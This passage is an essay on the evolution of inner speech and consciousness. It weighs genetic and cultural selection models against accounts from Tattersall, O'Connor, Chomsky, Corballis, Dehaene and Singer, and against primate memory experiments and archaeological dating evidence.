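The breeder's equation covers only differences that people inherit through their genes. If children pick up inner speech from the people around them, as Vygotsky and Dennett thought, G_TT and G_TL may both be close to zero. The equation then predicts almost no change, however useful the habit is. Yet habits can spread fast without genetic change. Reading, for example, has spread from a minority of the world's adults to most of them within a few centuries.

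Having children also matters less. A childless storyteller may influence how a whole village talks, because what counts is how many people learn from her. A cultural counterpart of the equation might look like this:

ΔT = (C_TL × b_L) + (C_TT × b_T) + D

Here b_L is how many more learners a person attracts by being good at talking to others, and b_T is how many more she attracts by talking to herself. The C terms, which replace the genetic ones, measure how much more T learners end up with because the person they learned from had more L or more T. D is the average change that learners make by themselves. This sketch follows George Price's general equation for selection, which allows offspring to differ systematically from their parents.

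For inner speech, b_T is probably tiny, because other people can't hear it. A child can copy a mother who mutters over her sewing, but not one who says the same words silently. The habit is therefore likely to spread in one of two other ways. Children may imitate good talkers and acquire inner speech along with fluency, which would make it a cultural by-product. Or each child may discover for herself that silent talk is useful, which would make D positive. If adults talked to themselves for an average of an hour a day, and each generation of children ended up doing so for five minutes longer than the adults they learned from, the average would double after 12 generations without anyone copying the habit or any genetic change.

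But if children keep talking to themselves because it helps them, the habit spreads because of its benefits, and calling it a "by-product" is misleading. The same applies to Dennett's own cultural story, in which people kept questioning themselves because they got useful answers. He could reply that he called subjectivity the by-product, not self-talk. On that reading, people learned to talk to themselves because it was useful, and became conscious subjects as a side effect.

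### Experience as a side effect

Robinson and his co-authors set three conditions for treating a trait as a by-product:

1. The trait isn't so harmful that selection should have removed it, unless it is inseparable from something useful.
2. Biologists can't point to both an obvious advantage and a plausible way for selection to have produced the trait.
3. There is at least a hypothesis about what it is a by-product of.

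The blind spot in the eye meets all three conditions. Nerve fibres leave the eye through a hole in the retina, which leaves a small area where people can't see. The blind spot isn't useful, but it results from the path the fibres take. Robinson and his co-authors think that phenomenal consciousness also meets the conditions. Nobody has evidence that it does serious harm, its advantage is in dispute, and it may come with any brain that is complex enough.

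A trait can meet the second condition merely because biologists haven't yet worked out what it is for. Robinson and his co-authors also discuss evidence that experience does something useful. During certain epileptic seizures, people seem to lose consciousness but may go on driving or playing the piano. They can't make important decisions or form new plans, so perhaps these abilities need consciousness. But the seizure could also disrupt consciousness and these abilities separately.

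The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Todd Grantham argued that consciousness is probably an adaptation, even if nobody knows its function, because it combines information from several senses in a complex way, and complex organs such as the eye are usually adaptations. Robinson and his co-authors reply that an unconscious system could do the combining, with the experience as a side effect. This is possible, but they have no independent evidence that the combining is unconscious.

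Their argument gives little support to the view that consciousness is a by-product of *language*. They link experience to complex brains, which dogs also have. They also say that access consciousness poses no special puzzle, since it contributes to thinking by definition. Inner speech does not meet their second condition for a similar reason, since it has the obvious advantage of helping with planning.

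Like Buss and colleagues, Mikhalevich thinks a by-product explanation has to show how the by-product comes with the main trait, and she adds that this requires tracing how the two develop together in the animal. Whether something is a by-product also depends on what counts as a single trait. Suppose selection favoured pain because its badness makes animals avoid injury. If the badness is itself a feeling, selection for it was also selection for experience. If the badness is only a signal that something is harmful, and the signal can work unconsciously, the feeling may be a by-product.

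Inner speech raises the same difficulty. If talking aloud and talking silently are two uses of one ability, asking whether one is a by-product of the other makes as little sense as asking whether humming is a by-product of singing. But brain damage can impair either one and spare the other, which is a reason to treat them as at least partly separate traits.

### An ability with no use yet

The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall argues in *An Evolutionary Framework for the Acquisition of Symbolic Cognition by Homo sapiens* (2008) that the brain changed when our species appeared, making symbolic thought possible, but that people did not use this ability until much later. His evidence is that signs of symbolic behaviour appear only well after the first people with modern skeletons. He thinks people had to discover the ability culturally, and plausibly did so by inventing language.

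This is an exaptation in Gould and Vrba's sense. Selection can't have favoured the brain change for its role in symbolic thought, since nobody was yet thinking symbolically. Reading shows that a capacity can exist long before it is used. Someone born 50,000 years ago could presumably have learned to read if writing had existed.

Tattersall's account supports only part of Dennett's. Tattersall and Dennett both give language a decisive role and deny that selection favoured the result for its own sake. But for Tattersall, symbolic thought was a by-product of whatever reorganised the brain, and language only put that kind of thought to use. He also uses "symbolic consciousness" to mean a way of thinking about the world, and doesn't say that people felt nothing before they had symbols.

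The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the ability went unused for so long. The late date for symbolic behaviour depends on which archaeological remains have survived, so people may have used symbols earlier. If they did, selection could have been improving the ability all along.

### Did it pay to think silently?

In *The Natural Selection of Private and Inner Speech* (2020), Sean O'Connor, an independent researcher, argues that selection favoured talking to oneself, and then favoured doing so silently. O'Connor starts from Vygotsky's sequence of social, private and inner speech. Once people could use speech to solve problems together, someone who could also use it to solve problems alone had an advantage. But others could overhear. If a man sees food out of reach and plans aloud how to get it, his companions may use the plan first. If he plans silently, he can come back for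 the food when they have gone.

O'Connor thinks this led to an arms race. When people planned selfishly in silence, others had a reason to read their faces. The planners then had a reason to control their expressions, and perhaps even to hide their motives from themselves. O'Connor compares them to gelada monkeys. Female geladas usually mate only with the dominant male and call loudly when they do. When they mate with other males, they are quieter and tend to keep further away from the dominant male.

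In terms of the breeder's equation, O'Connor claims that β_T was positive. That seems plausible, and both Dennett and Carruthers noticed the value of secrecy. But selection also needs genetic differences to work on. O'Connor supposes that mutations made private speech possible, and then inner speech. Perhaps no mutations were necessary. Anyone who could talk to others could already talk aloud to herself, and the geladas suggest that even monkeys can keep quiet when silence benefits them. If people simply learned to think silently, the habit was useful but wasn't a genetic adaptation. O'Connor admits that the theory will be hard to test.

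The neuroscientist Francisco Aboitiz looks for the adaptation in the phonological loop instead. He calls the loop a key innovation in human evolution, because a better memory for speech sounds let people learn and produce longer utterances. If he is right, selection may have favoured the loop because it helped people talk to each other, and they could then also use it to talk to themselves. A gene that improved the loop would raise both L and T and so add to their genetic covariance. This gives the by-product claim the developmental link that Mikhalevich asks for. It also narrows the claim, since the mechanism of inner speech would be an adaptation and only its private use a by-product.

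### Thought before speech

Chomsky thinks language began as a way of thinking, a view he has defended with the computer scientist Robert Berwick. *Wandering tales* (Corballis, 2013) quotes his account, in which "a rewiring of the brain took place in some individual" within the last 100,000 years. The rewiring gave this individual, whom Chomsky calls Prometheus, an operation called Merge, which joins two items into one and can then join the result to another item, without limit. For example, it can combine "red" with "berries", then "ripe" with "red berries". Speech came later, as a way of expressing thoughts that already had this structure.

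If so, the internalisation claim has the order backwards, because thought came first and people later put it into speech. Chomsky's order has the clear advantage that the first person with a new way of thinking might have benefited at once, whereas the first person with a new gift for conversation would have had nobody to talk to. But S.A. and G.S. could still find rules when they had hardly any grammar left. If people think with Merge, it must be able to survive damage that ruins their grammar.

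The breeder's equation also can't describe the crucial step in Chomsky's account, a single mutation with such a large effect. *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations* explains that the equation's usual form assumes that genetic differences follow a bell curve, as they tend to when many genes each have a small effect. This doesn't make Chomsky's account impossible.

Corballis complains that sudden-origin theories like Chomsky's and Tattersall's "smack of the miraculous". This seems a fairer criticism of Chomsky's theory than of Tattersall's, because Tattersall's second step is a cultural discovery, and cultural discoveries can be sudden.

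Corballis thinks that language grew gradually out of mental time travel, which is remembering past events and imagining future ones. He once believed that only humans could do this, but recordings of brain activity in rats made him doubt it. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, are active when the rat is at a particular place. They can also be active in sequence while the rat is standing still, as if it were going over a route in its head.

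In one experiment, rats explored an open area with 36 possible food locations and learned that one of them held a reward. Before a rat set off towards it, the cells often fired in a sequence that traced the route it was about to take, even if it had never gone that way before. These sequences are about ten times faster than the actual run. Corballis doesn't find the speed strange, because he can imagine his hour-long walk to work in less than a minute.

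On his account, language evolved so that people could share their memories and plans. If he is right, some of the abilities that Dennett credits to silent self-talk, such as recollecting and rehearsing, are much older than language. But the cells also run through routes while the rat sleeps, perhaps to strengthen its memory of them. The recordings show that a rat's brain can represent a route the rat isn't taking, but they don't show that the rat experiences the journey.

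Corballis also thinks people used their hands to communicate before they used their voices. Apes control their hands well but their voices poorly, and a bonobo named Kanzi learned to make requests by pointing to symbols on a keyboard. If language began as gesture, the first people to talk to themselves may have done so with their hands, and inner speech as a voice in the head would have come later.

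In *Human Singularity and Symbolic Tree Structures*, Dehaene proposes that the brain first built tree structures for shapes and numbers, and only later used this ability for language. A tree structure is a branching diagram of how the parts of an expression are grouped. For example, an "unlockable" door is one that nobody can lock if "un" is added to "lockable", or one that somebody can unlock if "able" is added to "unlock". Expressions like 3(x + 1) have the same kind of structure.

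Dehaene's evidence is partly archaeological. More than 1.5 million years ago, early humans were making almost perfect stone spheres and stone tools with two planes of symmetry. Dehaene admits that it isn't clear whether the makers needed tree structures for this. They may have copied a familiar shape and chipped away whatever looked wrong. He also considers whether one genetic change may have given several brain systems the ability to use tree structures at once, so that none of them had it first.

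If Dehaene is right, language reused an existing way of thinking. Symbolic thought would then not be a by-product of language, though inner speech could still be one.

### Consciousness before language, or both together

The neuroscientist Wolf Singer thinks language depends on consciousness. He points out that the newer areas of the human cortex mostly exchange signals with other parts of the cortex, not directly with the senses or muscles. They process the results of older areas much as the older areas process signals from the eyes and ears. Singer thinks this lets the brain represent its own activity. He also thinks conscious processing brings results from different senses together in a common form.

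This would have helped people develop symbols. Someone who wants to warn her family that the red berries by the river made her ill has to connect a colour, a place and a stomach ache. If she already experiences them as parts of one event, it is easier to find a sign for that event. Singer considers consciousness an adaptation, partly because it let people share what they knew and so made complex societies possible. He adds that conscious decisions leave memories, which affect what people do later.

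Singer's order fits the evidence that monkeys and crows have access consciousness. But combining information and remembering decisions are also forms of access. Robinson and his co-authors could grant that this processing is very useful and still ask whether experience contributes anything to it.

In *Bridging consciousness to our narrative brain* (2025), the linguist Antonio Benítez-Burraco and the philosopher Francesco Ferretti propose that language and consciousness helped each other develop. They start from the ability to connect events into a story, with characters who act for reasons. They believe that a simple form of this ability doesn't need language, and that it gives some animals a basic, mostly phenomenal consciousness. In their view, human consciousness consists largely of telling stories to oneself, and language makes these stories much richer.

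They explain the change by proposing that humans domesticated themselves. As selection favoured less aggressive people, groups became larger and friendlier, and people spent more time telling each other stories. This made their languages more complex, which let them tell themselves more complex stories and gave them more to share. On this account, inner speech was partly a cause and partly a by-product.

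In the breeder's equation, this would mean that β_T grew as L increased, since silent talk is more useful to someone with more to say. The idea is sensible but hard to disprove, because a feedback loop could explain early signs of storytelling whether they appeared before or after signs of complex language. Benítez-Burraco and Ferretti suggest looking for traces of narrative ability in extinct species, but they don't say which findings would prove them wrong. They also accept that animals have phenomenal experience, so their account doesn't support Dennett's subject claim.

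### How long can a monkey remember a sound?

Experiments on living primates can test one part of these histories. Silent speech is of little use for planning if the speaker forgets each word as soon as the next one comes. If monkeys remember sounds badly, the human lineage probably had to acquire something new before anyone could use inner speech to deliberate.

In a typical test, a monkey hears a sound and, after a wait, hears either the same sound or a different one. It has to indicate whether they match. *Achilles' Ear?* summarises results showing that monkeys need long training to learn this task, and that some never do. In several experiments, they were right less than 75 per cent of the time after a wait of 40 seconds or less. With things they see or touch, they learn faster and can still get about 75 per cent right after ten minutes or more. The one chimpanzee the paper mentions also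 did worse with sounds.

In 2012, Brian Scott, Mortimer Mishkin and Pingbo Yin found that hearing another sound during the wait was a bigger problem for their rhesus monkeys than the wait itself. The monkeys did well if the matching sound came straight after the first one, but much worse if a single different sound came in between, as if the new sound had overwritten the old one. The researchers concluded that the monkeys relied largely or entirely on a passive trace of the sound rather than actively keeping it in mind. People avoid this problem by rehearsing the sound in the phonological loop.

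The contrast isn't absolute. *Achilles' Ear?* found that people also remember sounds less well than sights or touches. *Formant-Based Recognition of Words and Other Naturalistic Sounds in Rhesus Monkeys* reports that macaques can learn a range of complex sounds, including words, and recognise them in the long term, though training them is slow. *Categorical Auditory Working Memory in Crows* describes crows that could hold in mind whether a sound had risen or fallen in pitch, and sort new sounds the same way. So a good memory for sounds can evolve in a species without language.

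These experiments support Aboitiz's view that the phonological loop was an important change, but they don't show what it was originally for. Selection could have favoured a better memory for sounds because it helped people learn words from their parents, or because it helped them keep a plan in mind. The experiments also don't establish whether monkeys have experiences, since a monkey that forgets a sound may still have experienced it.

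In humans, the motor cortex connects directly to the nucleus ambiguus, a group of cells in the brainstem that controls the larynx. According to Corballis, this connection seems to be unique to humans and may explain why people can control their voices much more precisely than chimpanzees can. Any selection for it probably favoured making sounds aloud rather than silent speech, which doesn't move the larynx.

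So at least part of the machinery of speech probably evolved for sounds that other people could hear. This fits the view that inner speech reuses something that evolved for conversation. But it doesn't refute Chomsky, who can say that people had an inner language before they evolved a way to voice it. It doesn't refute Corballis's gestural theory either, since the voice could have taken over from the hands.

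### Dating the first symbols

Inner speech and experience leave no fossils, so archaeologists have to work from skulls and things people made. Estimates of when symbolic thought began differ by more than a million years.

*Language as a mental capacity* (2026) dates the threshold for symbolic thought to about 1.8 million years ago, when early *Homo erectus* appeared. Its main evidence is brain size. The average brain weighed about 400 grams in *Australopithecus*, 600 in *Homo habilis* and 930 in early *Homo erectus*, compared with about 1,350 in people today. From these weights, it estimates that early *Homo erectus* had about 59 billion neurons, against about 86 billion in modern humans. It also cites better tools, a richer diet and an extra copy of a gene that affects how brain cells connect.

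The paper calls its evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive", but it may be weaker than that. Nobody can count neurons in a fossil skull, so the figures assume that extinct humans had about as many neurons per gram of brain as living primates do. The paper associates the same gene copy with *Homo habilis*, a million years earlier, so the gene isn't evidence for this date in particular. And *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island much later, seems to have behaved in fairly complex ways with a brain of only about 380 grams, which would make weight a poor guide to what a brain can do.

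The table sets this proposal beside some of the main finds.

| Years ago | Find or proposed event |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools |
| 1.8 million | Threshold for symbolic thought, according to *Language as a mental capacity* |
| 1.76 million | Earliest known Acheulean tools, a tradition that came to include symmetrical hand axes |
| 300,000 to 200,000 | *Homo sapiens* appears |
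| Less than 100,000 | Chomsky's proposed date for the origin of language |
| At least 70,000 | Ochre engraved with parallel lines and triangles, from Blombos Cave in South Africa |

The engraved ochre is much better evidence of symbol use than a hand axe is. An axe is useful whether or not its maker used symbols, and a regular edge makes it cut better. The triangles scratched on the ochre have no obvious practical use. But they don't show that their maker had language, let alone inner speech.

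Archaeological finds can show only the latest date by which an ability existed. People who told stories, painted their skin and carved wood might leave no trace of this after 100,000 years. Many archaeologists see a sudden burst of ornaments, cave art and better tools within the past 100,000 years, and some take it as a sign of fully developed language. Others see a slow build-up over 250,000 to 300,000 years. Corballis favours the slow build-up, and thinks it unlikely that our ancestors' brains changed dramatically so long after the species appeared.

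The early and late dates may be compatible. *Language as a mental capacity* is about when brains became able to handle symbols, while the ochre shows people using them. Tattersall also separates the ability from its use, though he places the brain change at the origin of our own species. To choose between these two accounts, researchers would need evidence of abilities that people had but weren't using, which is hard to find even in living people.

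The dates also don't settle whether inner speech is an adaptation. A late origin could still have left enough time for selection, since 100,000 years is about 4,000 generations. Even if T rose 40 times more slowly than in the first row of the table of invented numbers, it would have risen by two standard deviations in that time. An early origin would have given selection longer to act, but it wouldn't show that selection favoured inner speech.

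Genetic evidence may eventually be more useful than stone tools. Researchers could test whether identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how much they talk to themselves, and whether the genes involved also affect how well people speak. This would give estimates of G_TT and G_TL for people today. If both were close to zero, inner speech would probably be a learned habit, and the genetic question would mostly no longer arise. Otherwise, ancient DNA might show when the relevant genes became common, as O’Connor hopes. It would still be hard to tell whether those genes spread because people talked to themselves or to each other.
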